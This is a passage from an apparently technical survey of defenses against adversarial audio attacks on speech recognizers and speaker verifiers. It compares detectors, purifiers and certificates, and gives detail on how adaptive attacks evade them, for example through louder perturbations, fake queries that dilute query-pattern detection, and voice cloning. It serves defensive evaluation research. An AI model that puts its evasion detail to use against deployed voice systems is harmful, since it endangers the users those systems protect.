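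| Recognizer | Ordinary attack: loudness | AUC | Quieter attack: loudness | AUC | Main attack: loudness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | −44.5 | 1.00 | −27.3 | 0.47 | −18.4 | 0.34 |
| LSTM, English | −33.3 | 1.00 | −24.2 | 0.53 | −14.0 | 0.30 |
| LSTM with language model, English | −36.5 | 0.95 | −29.8 | 0.74 | −16.8 | 0.43 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | −31.4 | 0.99 | −29.8 | 0.52 | −4.1 | 0.38 |
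| wav2vec 2.0, German | −50.9 | 1.00 | −41.7 | 0.44 | −10.9 | 0.26 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | −49.4 | 0.99 | −35.5 | 0.53 | −8.0 | 0.29 |
| Transformer, English | −53.5 | 1.00 | −39.8 | 0.76 | −14.7 | 0.25 |

On five of the seven recognizers, an attack quieter than the main one reduced the detector to roughly chance. Its perturbation had to be only 1.5 dB louder than the ordinary attack's for the Mandarin wav2vec model, and 9 to 17 dB louder for the other four. For the German model, the perturbation was −41.7 dB, which is quieter than the ordinary attack on three of the other recognizers. The noise level in the main attack therefore reflects that attack's settings more than the noise needed to evade the detector.

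The second check compares transcripts before and after a low-pass filter and a denoiser. Against the main attack, it was 88% to 97% accurate on average, depending on the type of classifier. The paper does not report its accuracy on the quieter attacks. The main attack's examples had been optimized to evade DistriBlock but not to survive filtering, so the attacker knew about only half of the defense. Hussain and colleagues evaded their own filter comparison with a perturbation only about 1 dB louder.

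### Classifiers trained on known attacks

A defender can also train a classifier to distinguish adversarial recordings from ordinary ones, as Samizade and colleagues did in 2020 using spectral features. Such a classifier needs no second transcript and can run before the recognizer, but it may learn only the features of one attack method. Däubener and colleagues argue that this detector and an earlier one, which examined a recognizer's internal activity, are easy to circumvent because they were trained for particular attacks.

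DistriBlock's neural network can be used to test this worry, although it takes the recognizer's output statistics as input instead of the spectrum. It was trained on only 80 Carlini-Wagner examples and 80 ordinary recordings. The table compares its average AUC with that of the median score, which needed no adversarial examples.

| Attack | Trained network | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (in the training data) | 0.989 | 0.989 |
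| Masking-based | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.796 | 0.866 |
| Genetic, untargeted | 0.694 | 0.597 |
| Deleting faint components, untargeted | 0.919 | 0.898 |

The network detected the masking-based attack well, but that attack starts from a Carlini-Wagner example and then reshapes its noise. Against PGD, the network's AUC was roughly at chance level, at 0.50 on one recognizer and 0.52 on another. The genetic attack was hard for both detectors, perhaps because it changed relatively few words.

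The detectors would also perform worse in use than their AUCs suggest. When the threshold was set to catch at least half of the untargeted attacks, the median score falsely flagged 49% of ordinary recordings, and the network flagged 15%.

MVP-EARS generalized better across attacks in its own tests. After training on Carlini-Wagner examples, it detected more than 99% of the black-box examples. Its classifier's only input is how much the transcripts differ, which depends less on how the attacker made the perturbation. However, both attacks targeted a chosen phrase, so this was an easier change than going from targeted to untargeted attacks.

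Training a detector on more attacks does not stop an adaptive attacker. A neural detector is differentiable, so the attacker can add its output to the attack's loss. The main adaptive attack on DistriBlock reduced its neural network's accuracy to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### One model at different precisions

Running several recognizers takes memory and computing time. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) instead gets different transcripts from one recognizer by doing its calculations in three number formats that graphics cards already support. Just above 1, neighboring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart in FP32, 0.001 in FP16 and 0.008 in BF16, so the formats round slightly differently at each stage of the network. These differences can be enough to break a minimal adversarial example.

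The detector transcribes the recording in all three formats and averages the word error rate over the three pairs of transcripts. Suppose two formats give "open the front door" and the third gives "open the font floor". The pairwise error rates are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is 0.33. The detector rejects the recording if the score is unusually high for ordinary speech.

PVP can also be used without a detector, by choosing the format at random for each recording. For a CTC recognizer attacked in FP32, this made 39% of the transcripts differ from the attacker's phrase, but the word error rate against that phrase was only 11%, so most of the attacker's words remained. The experiment does not measure how many of the speaker's true words were recovered.

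As a detector, PVP worked best on the CTC and recurrent encoder-decoder models, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on LibriSpeech. Its AUCs were 0.75 to 0.78 on a Transformer and 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper. DistriBlock did better on almost all these models, with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99. PVP has the advantage of comparing only text, but the defender still has to control how the model runs.

Pizarro and colleagues then attacked all three formats together by averaging the losses for the target phrase. Their attack, which resembles the joint attack that Zeng and colleagues did not try, produced the exact target phrase every time. They also tested DistriBlock's mean entropy and two hybrids, one combining PVP's score with mean entropy and the other measuring mean entropy in each format. The table gives the range over three German CTC models. A lower SNRseg means more noise, and the ordinary attack's SNRseg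 was 19.0 to 20.0 dB.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | SNRseg, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| Mean entropy | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| PVP and mean entropy | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Mean entropy in each format | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

Evading PVP alone took 1 to 2.4 dB more noise. The hybrids required 10 to 20 dB more, which could make the attack audible, but a better attack might need less, since these attacks ran for 1,000 steps and the ordinary ones for 4,000. The supplement to *DistriBlock* also describes a more efficient attack on a very similar recognizer, a German wav2vec 2.0 model trained with the CTC loss. It lowered a single-score detector's AUC to 0.44 with only 3 dB more noise by the same measure. That attack may have targeted a different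 score, but it suggests that the entropy part of the hybrids is easier to evade than the table implies.

### The comparison with EMPIR

An image defense called EMPIR had already combined several separately trained classifiers of different numerical precision in 2020, from full 32-bit down to 4-bit. The defense relied on the assumption that an image that fools one classifier will not fool the others. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the ensemble as a whole and cut its accuracy to 1.5%.

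EMPIR and PVP both rely on the assumption that a perturbation fitted to one precision will fail at another. Both tests undermine this assumption, because an attacker who includes every precision in the search can find a perturbation that works at all of them. PVP should be easier to attack this way because its three versions share one set of weights and use relatively fine number formats, so they resemble one another more than EMPIR's separately trained networks do. The small increase in noise is consistent with this.

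The comparison is limited because EMPIR is meant to return the correct label, whereas PVP's detector only has to reject the recording. The 1.5% is the share of images classified correctly under an untargeted attack. Pizarro and colleagues required the attack to produce an exact phrase and measured how much noise that took, so their results include no comparable figure. PVP's disagreement score also depends on a whole sentence, so differences can appear in more places.

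Pizarro and colleagues argue that an ensemble like EMPIR would suit speech poorly because of the memory it needs and because transcripts of different lengths are hard to combine. The memory requirement is a real drawback, but combining the transcripts is less of an obstacle because ROVER, the voting method that Olivier and Raj used, was designed for it.

### Watching a sequence of queries

Some black-box attacks submit thousands of nearly identical recordings while they search for one that works. A service can look for that pattern even if every recording seems harmless by itself. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, detect it with audio fingerprints, the method that music-identification apps use. Their system works as follows:

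1. Compute the recording's spectrum over time and find its strongest peaks.
2. Store the peaks' frequencies and times as a fingerprint, which changes little when someone adds slight noise.
3. Compare each new fingerprint with those of the last 75 queries.
4. Raise an alarm if the weighted average similarity exceeds a threshold, chosen so that 0.1% of ordinary clips would trigger it.

The system's detection rates were 98% for CommanderSong, 85% for Devil's Whisper, 84% for Qin and colleagues' masking-based attack and 82.5% for Carlini-Wagner. Guo and colleagues calculate these rates by multiplying the number of alarms by 75 and dividing by the number of queries, so the rates are not the share of attacks detected. A Carlini-Wagner attack with 1,000 queries set off about 11 alarms, which gives 82.5%, and a service could block the user after the first alarm.

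An attacker can dilute the pattern with unrelated recordings. The table gives the detection rate when a share of the queries are fake.

| Attack | No fakes | 50% fake | 60% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | 98% | 76% | 5% |
| Devil's Whisper | 85% | 33% | 0% |
| Masking-based | 84% | 84% | 3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.5% | 80% | 0% |

Making 60% of the queries fake adds only 1.5 fake queries for each real one, or 1,500 for an attack that needs 1,000, though Guo and colleagues argue that it would greatly increase the resources the attack needs. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts if the service keeps a separate history for each.

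An attacker could also try to change the fingerprint. Guo and colleagues shifted the pitch, moved the waveform and masked frequencies, and found little effect on the transcripts. They take this as a sign that such transformations make poor adaptive attacks. But a change that preserves the transcript may be ideal for an attacker if it also alters the fingerprint, and the paper does not report how much these changes lowered the similarity score.

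The tests also cover few of the query-heavy attacks that the defense suits best. CommanderSong, the masking-based attack and Carlini-Wagner all use the model's gradients. An attacker with the weights can run every step on a private copy and send the service only the finished recording, so the detection rates for these attacks assume that the attacker sends unnecessary queries. Devil's Whisper does query commercial services, but uses a local substitute model to keep the number low. Attacks that estimate gradients or evolve a recording through queries alone can need 30,000 to 150,000 queries. Guo and colleagues list several such attacks but did not test them.

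The system cannot detect an attack prepared entirely elsewhere, including perturbations transferred from a public model, universal perturbations, and commands played once to a home assistant. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attacks generated in a single step are a growing problem for their method. The threshold comes from a random stream of clips, so it is unknown how often the system would flag customers who resubmit the same file after a failed upload.

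## Defenses for speaker verification

Most of the defenses described so far protect a transcript. A speaker verifier instead outputs a single score for how closely a voice resembles the one on file. This gives the attacker a simpler target, but it also lets the defender alter the recording more heavily, because the words don't have to stay intelligible.

### One score and a threshold

When a customer enrolls, a neural network turns their speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. At each login, the network computes an embedding of the new recording x, and the verifier compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

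s(x) = e(x) · e₀ / (‖e(x)‖ · ‖e₀‖)

Here e(x) is the new embedding and e₀ the enrolled one. The verifier accepts the speaker if s(x) reaches a threshold τ.

An attacker may want to cause a false acceptance, where an impostor's recording scores above the threshold τ, or a false rejection, where the real speaker scores below it. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) calls the first a targeted attack because the recording has to match one particular person. A false rejection could lock a customer out or keep a surveillance system from recognizing a voice.

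Raising the threshold τ makes it harder to get an impostor accepted but easier to get a real customer rejected, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose impostors usually score 0.1 and real customers 0.7. If τ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, an impostor has to raise their score by 0.4 instead of 0.3, but an attacker who wants a customer rejected has to lower the customer's score by only 0.2 instead of 0.3.

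An attacker on speaker verification can use the system's score as the loss, without having to match a transcript letter by letter. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) introduced FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from the score, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights. FAKEBOB also estimates the threshold for accepting a speaker, according to *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

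Much of the evidence on defenses comes from speaker identification, a related task in which the system picks the speaker from a fixed list. In the identification tests below, the attacker succeeds if the system picks any wrong speaker, which is closer to a false rejection than to impersonation. A defense that withstands such an attack should also withstand an impersonation attack of the same strength, but one that fails may still make impersonation harder.

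### Rebuilding the voice

A defender can pass each recording through a model that reconstructs typical speech. One option is a self-supervised model, which learns from unlabeled recordings. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* that researchers have used such models both to purify recordings and to detect attacks. Like the vocoder defenses for speech recognition, a neural reconstruction is usually differentiable, so an attacker who has the model's weights can include it in the search for an adversarial example.

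Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses*, measured how much those weights matter. The task was to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers from 1,283 recordings. The study tested three generative defenses:

- DefenseGAN, which Wu and colleagues also tested, works here on the spectrogram. The results were too smooth, so the defense averaged them with the original.
- A variational autoencoder compresses the spectrogram into a random code and rebuilds it. The researchers trained it to remove noise.
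- The vocoder is similar to the one that Żelasko and colleagues put in front of speech recognizers.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Identity" means BPDA with the identity approximation, and "exact" means true gradients through the defense. The noise defense adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to samples that range from −1 to 1.

| Defense | Clean | Iterative attack, ε = 0.001 | Iterative attack, ε = 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner |
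|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| DefenseGAN, identity | 95.9 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 60.9 |
| Autoencoder, identity | 90.8 | 71.4 | 34.2 | 71.1 |
| Autoencoder, exact | 91.6 | 22.3 | 4.1 | 52.5 |
| Vocoder, identity | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder, exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| Noise | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Noise, then vocoder, exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 92.8 |

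At ε = 0.01, the vocoder looked like an almost perfect defense against attacks that used the identity gradient, but it was useless once they used the exact gradient. As with WaveGuard's Mel inversion, the identity approximation fails because the output samples no longer line up with the input samples. Joshi and colleagues use the identity gradient to represent an attacker who lacks the vocoder's weights, but such an attacker could train their own vocoder and use its gradients, which would probably work much better than the identity.

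The paper recommends the vocoder combined with noise and reports an average accuracy of 93% under attack. That average matches only the results with the identity gradient. With exact gradients, the average over the same attacks is about 76%, the same as for noise alone.

After training on noisy speech, the speaker network still identified 98% of speakers at a noise level of σ = 0.2, while Olivier and Raj's speech recognizer, also trained on noise, got 16% of words wrong at σ = 0.02. However, Chen and colleagues criticize this test because the attack did not properly account for the randomness. Their own attack, which averaged gradients over noise draws (expectation over transformation, EOT), made added noise ineffective as a defense.

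Joshi and colleagues used adversarial training as their baseline. After PGD training at ε = 0.001, accuracy was 90% against an attack of the same strength but only 20% against one ten times larger. Training at ε = 0.01 lowered clean accuracy to 71%, and accuracy under attack was still only 39%. Training with larger perturbations did not converge. The earlier *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) considered perturbations only up to 0.005.

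### Comparing scores instead of transcripts

Speaker verification produces a single score, so a defender can add different noise to several copies of a recording and average the scores or vote on the decisions, without the word alignment that ROVER needs. *Voting for the right answer* (2021) proposed voting as a defense. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers had tested this and similar defenses only against a few attacks that did not take them into account.

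Detectors can compare scores too. The learnable mask detector hides selected parts of the spectrogram and checks how much the similarity between embeddings changes. Another detector masks the mel spectrogram and uses a diffusion model to fill in the gaps. Bai and colleagues note that the filled-in audio is often too distorted for verification afterward, and that the right detection threshold may vary with the model and the recordings. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (2023), an overview of the field, also cites detectors that use neural vocoders, and twin-model detectors, which check whether two verifiers give consistent results.

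Let g be the mask or the vocoder. An impostor then needs a perturbation δ for which

s(x + δ) ≥ τ and |s(x + δ) − s(g(x + δ))| ≤ d

where d is the largest difference that the detector tolerates. The attacker can add both conditions to the loss and raise the two scores together. For a twin-model detector, the second score comes from the other verifier. WaveGuard's attacker had to make two transcripts agree at nearly every letter, whereas this one has to bring two numbers close together. That should be easier when the gradients through g are equally good.

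Chen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested the twin-model detector, or an earlier classifier-based detector, against adaptive attacks. Joshi and colleagues say the classifier also fails on attacks missing from its training data.

### Twenty-two transformations in one test

Chen and colleagues compared 22 transformations under the same conditions, first against attackers who ignored them and then against attackers who knew every detail. Fourteen alter the waveform, through rounding, noise, smoothing, downsampling, filtering or compression. The other eight are versions of their own method, FeCo (feature compression), which works on the spectral features:

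1. Compute the features for all N frames of the recording, about 100 per second.
2. Pick a fifth of the frames at random as starting centers.
3. Assign every frame to the nearest center, move each center to the average of its frames, and repeat. This is k-means clustering.
4. Replace each cluster with its average and pass only these averages to the speaker model.

FeCo uses k-means to group similar frames and keeps only each group's average, which shrinks a one-second recording from 100 feature vectors to about 20. Averaging partly cancels changes that differ between similar frames, but a change that pushes all of them the same way survives. The clusters differ on each run because k-means starts from random centers. Standard k-means also scrambles the order of the frames, which would ruin a transcript but leaves much of the information about the voice. A variant of FeCo preserves more of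 the order. The versions also differ in which stage of the feature processing they compress and what fraction of the vectors they keep.

The first experiment used 1,000 recordings of ten speakers and an older statistical speaker model from Kaldi. The table gives accuracy in percent against attacks that were not adapted to the defense. PGD and FAKEBOB could change each sample by at most 0.002, or about 66 in 16-bit units. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the perturbation, and its setting κ controls how far past the decision boundary it must push the recording.

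| Defense | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Rounding, q = 512 | 86.8 | 61.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 | 91.3 |
| Noise 16 dB below the speech | 89.2 | 77.8 | 89.1 | 78.5 | 95.4 |
| Average smoothing | 98.1 | 0.0 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| AMR | 96.8 | 6.4 | 94.8 | 24.6 | 94.2 |
| AAC, constant bit rate | 92.7 | 2.8 | 83.6 | 8.1 | 76.4 |
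| AAC, variable bit rate | 99.8 | 0.0 | 89.7 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.4 | 71.1 |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| FeCo | 94.0 | 16.3 | 91.4 | 42.0 | 85.5 |

With AMR compression, the model was 94% accurate against FAKEBOB but only 6% accurate against PGD, although the two perturbations were about equally loud, 31 to 33 dB below the speech. FAKEBOB stops as soon as it succeeds, while PGD keeps optimizing for all of its steps. The model's average loss was 0.9 on FAKEBOB's recordings and 46 on PGD's. A transformation that stops an attack that succeeds by a narrow margin may therefore do almost nothing against an equally loud attack that succeeds by a wide one, even when neither attacker knows about the transformation.

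### When the attacker knows the transformation

In their adaptive attacks, Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients through smoothing and filtering, used BPDA with the identity function in the backward pass for rounding and compression, and used EOT for added noise and FeCo. These attacks made most of the transformations ineffective.

They also designed an attack specifically for FeCo. It makes an adversarial recording for the undefended model, copies each frame five times, and converts the result back to audio, in the hope that FeCo's clustering will merge the copies into the original frames. Clustering returned nearly the same frames, but in a different order. Averaging gradients over random starting cluster centers worked better and produced changes that were harder to hear.

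The exceptions were the codecs with a constant bit rate: Opus, Speex, AMR and the constant-bit-rate versions of AAC and MP3. BPDA did not make PGD any more effective against them. The adaptive Carli­ni-Wagner attack did lower accuracy, but its perturbations were about 20 dB louder for AAC and 18 dB louder for MP3 than the ordinary attack's, close to the 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner needed to get a phrase through MP3. The variable-bit-rate versions were far less robust. The same attack cut accuracy by 70 points for AAC and 60 for MP3, with a perturbation at most about 4 dB louder.

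This exception is weak evidence that the codecs are robust, because PGD had already reduced accuracy with the constant-rate codecs to between 0% and 17% while ignoring them. An attacker who knows about the codec can use PGD when BPDA does worse. BPDA fails here because its gradient is poor. Chen and colleagues suggest that these codecs shift the sound in time, so that the gradient lands on the wrong samples, and propose aligning the two waveforms first.

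In the black-box tests, the ranking of constant and variable bit rates reversed when FAKEBOB sent its queries through the codec. Accuracy fell from 76% to 23% for constant-rate AAC and from 71% to 54% for constant-rate MP3, but rose for the variable-rate versions. Chen and colleagues explain that a changing bit rate makes the score fluctuate, which disrupts FAKEBOB's gradient estimate. However, an attacker who could query an undefended copy of the model would do better against the variable-rate versions by ignoring the codec, which left accuracy at only 35% for AAC and 32% for MP3. Against such an attacker, constant-rate MP3 gives more protection than variable-rate MP3 in the black-box test as well.

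It is also unclear how much the bit rate's variability matters in the white-box tests. The constant-bit-rate versions ran at low rates, 15 kilobits per second for AAC and 24 for MP3, and changed the waveform much more than the variable ones. Heavier compression could explain both their greater resistance and their lower accuracy on clean speech. Comparing the two types at the same average bit rate would separate the effect of variability from that of heavier compression.

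Noise and FeCo withstood adaptive FAKEBOB because their randomness also disturbs the attack's gradient estimates. The attack used 50 noisy queries per estimate and ran for at most 200 rounds. An attacker with a larger query budget could average out more of the randomness.

### FeCo with adversarial training

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained AudioNet, a convolutional network, to identify 251 speakers under attack by ten-step PGD. They trained it once without a transformation and once with each of several built in. The table shows accuracy in percent under adaptive attacks. The last column gives the average signal-to-noise ratio of the Carlini-Wagner recordings at κ = 1. A lower ratio means a louder perturbation.

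| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Carlini-Wagner, accuracy | Carlini-Wagner, SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 55.9 dB |
| Adversarial | 95.7 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 0.0 | 37.0 dB |
| With rounding | 95.7 | 72.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 | 0.7 | 46.6 dB |
| With noise | 95.6 | 61.1 | 59.2 | 94.7 | 9.3 | 36.2 dB |
| With average smoothing | 93.6 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 35.5 dB |
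| With FeCo | 97.8 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 29.9 dB |

Adversarial training alone forced the Carlini-Wagner attack to use a perturbation 19 dB louder. Adding rounding appeared to improve robustness to PGD, but the Carlini-Wagner attack then succeeded almost every time with a perturbation 10 dB quieter than it needed against adversarial training alone. The rounding step had probably interfered with PGD, making the model look more robust than it was. Adding smoothing made adversarial training less effective.

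FeCo did far better than the rest, but part of its lead came from weak attack settings. The attacks in the table averaged gradients over 50 random draws. Chen and colleagues then varied the number of draws, the number of steps and the step size on a random subset of 1,000 recordings until accuracy stopped falling. Accuracy leveled off at 60.62% for FeCo, with 275 draws, 100 steps and a step size of ε/20, and at 47.0% for adversarial training alone. FeCo's lead shrank from about 32 points to 13.62.

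The tuned attack on FeCo needed 27,500 passes through the model for each recording (275 × 100), compared with 100 for adversarial training alone, which is the increase of two orders of magnitude that the paper reports. This matters a great deal to a researcher testing thousands of recordings, but less to an attacker who needs only one, since 27,500 passes would take less than five minutes at ten milliseconds each.

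Allowing a louder perturbation also defeated the combination. At κ = 25, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded nearly every time, with the speech only 15.6 dB above the perturbation. The recordings' estimated listening quality (PESQ) was 1.40 out of 4.5, so listeners would very likely notice the noise. By this measure, FeCo is useful when someone can hear the recording, but it does not stop the attack.

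The leveling off is good evidence that more draws and steps of the same kind would not help, but a different gradient might. The k-means step in FeCo assigns each frame to exactly one cluster. Gradients pass through the cluster averages, but they don't show how a small change would move a frame to another cluster. Prescott and colleagues solved the same problem in attacks on neural codecs by using a weighted average during the search. Chen and colleagues mention a soft version of k-means as another way to build the defense, but their adaptive attacks don't use it.

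Neither training method defends against every attack. The Kenansville attack, which deletes faint components of speech, reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 0.03%. Adding either FeCo or noise raised it to 40%, which suggests that FeCo's randomness helped more than its clustering.

### Diffusion purifiers and learned noise

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) applied diffusion models to this task with a purifier called DAP. Its denoiser is trained on adversarial examples and runs directly on the suspect recording, without first adding noise as AudioPure does. Bai and colleagues say this gives better sound quality but takes longer and requires a large set of adversarial audio. The purifier may also work less well against attacks outside that set, as happened with the denoiser that Wu and colleagues trained for spoken digits.

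Later purifiers use the text of the recording as a guide, work on a compressed spectrogram to save time, or choose the amount of noise separately for each recording. Bai and colleagues tested whether the denoising is needed by comparing AudioPure with a version that adds the noise and leaves it in. On the VoxCeleb1 dataset, under a 50-step gradient attack, the two had very similar equal error rates (where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal) at every noise level they tried.

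Their noise predictor, PnP, published in July 2026, therefore drops the denoiser and learns what noise to add:

x̂ = w₁ · x + w₂ · (λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · z)

Here u(x) is the normalized output of a neural network that takes the recording as input, z is fresh Gaussian noise, λ sets the balance between u(x) and z, and w₁ and w₂ set the levels of the recording and the noise. During training, the network receives a clean recording and an adversarial version of it. It learns to make both outputs resemble the clean original in a fixed verifier's embedding, so the verifier needs no retraining.

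Bai and colleagues tested PnP on four verifiers. They report results separately for white-box, black-box and "defender-aware adaptive" attacks, so the attacker knew the defense only in the last group. They describe PnP as competitive with earlier purifiers in robustness, effect on genuine speakers and speed.

PnP's speed should make it easier to test with adaptive attacks. It takes 0.014 seconds per second of audio, while Kayhan and Yan's purifier needed about 48 seconds per recording. An attacker can compute gradients through PnP's network in one pass, and can run hundreds of steps with many noise draws at each. The attacker needs to average over these draws because z is ordinary random noise, and Chen and colleagues found that added noise fails as a defense once the attacker averages over it.

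*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) examines how well someone can remove a perturbation from a voice recording, as *De-AntiFake* did for voice cloning. It distinguishes ignorant, semi-informed and well-informed removers, and reports that all three could reduce the perturbation's effect on the speaker information a model extracts.

### Certificates for speaker models

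Randomized smoothing can certify a speaker model's decision by taking a majority vote over copies of a recording with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If a verifier rejects a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the majority to acceptances, regardless of what the attacker knows. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

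Speaker models' tolerance for noise also allows a larger certified radius. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.256. Spread evenly over a four-second clip, that is about 33 units per sample, compared with 1.7 at the σ = 0.01 used for speech recognition. If all 100,000 noisy copies produced the same output, the radius would be about 0.76, enough to cover every perturbation within Chen and colleagues' limit of 0.002 per sample on a four-second clip, but not on a twelve-second one.

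*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) applies randomized smoothing to speaker identification. A system that returns the speaker with the nearest embedding gives a label but not the probability needed for the robustness certificate. The paper therefore uses a smoothed classifier to classify the speaker's gender first, then identifies the speaker. It reports higher certified accuracy with this step than without it.

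Korzh, Karimov and colleagues describe their 2024 paper, *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, as pioneering certification for speaker recognition, although the 2019 paper had already reported certified accuracy. They adapt smoothing to systems that learn each speaker from a few recordings and choose the speaker whose average embedding is nearest. These systems are closer to how people enroll in practice, since a customer can be added without retraining the network.

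A certificate's guarantee depends on where the defender adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) warns that noise added to spectral features certifies the features and not the waveform, so a feature radius is not comparable to a waveform radius. Similarly, if a system amplifies a quiet recording tenfold before adding noise, a radius of 0.256 covers only 0.0256 in the original recording. The paper recommends reporting these details with the radius, because processing after the noise can change the perturbation's geometry by orders of magnitude.

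Even a large radius would cover only small changes to a recording, and an attacker with samples of the customer's voice can clone it instead. When Chen and colleagues tried this on the ten-speaker system, 96% of cloned recordings passed as the real speaker. With the transformations in place, 66% to 95% still passed, even though the cloning had not been adapted to them.

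## How the evaluations failed and how to test a defense

Many audio defenses looked strong until someone designed a better attack. The same thing had happened to defenses for image classifiers a few years earlier, and the people who broke those defenses explained in detail what had gone wrong.

### Three rounds of broken image defenses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Many missed adversarial images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten, in both white-box and black-box settings, by choosing a suitable loss function for each. The detectors relied on properties that supposedly set adversarial images apart from natural ones, but these properties are not intrinsic to adversarial images.

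In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients in seven of the nine defenses that one conference had accepted, and they circumvented all seven. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts masked gradients into shattered, stochastic, and exploding or vanishing ones. In audio, rounding can cause shattered gradients, added noise can cause stochastic ones, and the repeated phase estimates in WaveGuard's Mel inversion can cause exploding or vanishing ones.

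Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses their designers tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied, including the temporal-dependency check for audio, using only well-known tools. The designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for defenses in general.

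### What makes an adaptive attack strong

Tramèr and colleagues start with plain gradient descent on the simplest loss that might work, and add components only if that fails. Each added component is another place to make a mistake, and a complex attack is hard to diagnose when it fails. The original evaluation of one image detector used an attack that summed four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. On one standard dataset, this cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% without ever triggering the detector.

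The attack should also be optimized against the whole defense, including any preprocessing, because a perturbation optimized for the classifier alone may fail after the other steps. If one component determines the outcome, the attacker can target only that component.

The attack's loss function has to be consistent, meaning that a better value always brings the attacker closer to success. One defense gave each class its own detector and chose the class whose detector scored highest. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But raising every detector's score by the same amount also raises that score, without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class, tried to raise its score above all the others, and repeated the search for every possible target. At a 5% false alarm rate, accuracy under attack fell from 55%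 to 37%, so the defense is much weaker than the original paper claimed but still gives some protection.

Finally, the attack's search has to run until it stops improving. For an ensemble of image classifiers, the designers reported 48% accuracy under an attack that ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues then gradually improved the attack without changing the defense or the size of the perturbation.

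| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different algorithm for the remaining images | 5% |
| More attempts with that algorithm | 0% |

The designers had tested several attacks, but three were close variants, so they were likely to fail together. The attack that finally broke the defense instead starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary toward the original.

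A weak attack also makes adversarial training less effective, because the model learns to resist only the adversarial examples that attack can find. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues found the same when they added smoothing to an adversarially trained speaker model.

Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks, was tested on four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

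### The same faults in audio

Six faults recur in the tests of audio defenses:

- Some papers include no adaptive attack. The designers of ADAGIO left one out because they considered it too slow.
- Some adaptive attacks fail to converge. Yang and colleagues' attack on their own temporal check often failed, although Tramèr and colleagues later evaded the check every time.
- Some attacks ignore the defense's randomness. Chen and colleagues made this criticism of Joshi and colleagues' test of added noise in speaker recognition.
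- Many samples are small. Yang and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on 50 recordings per dataset, and Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard on 100.
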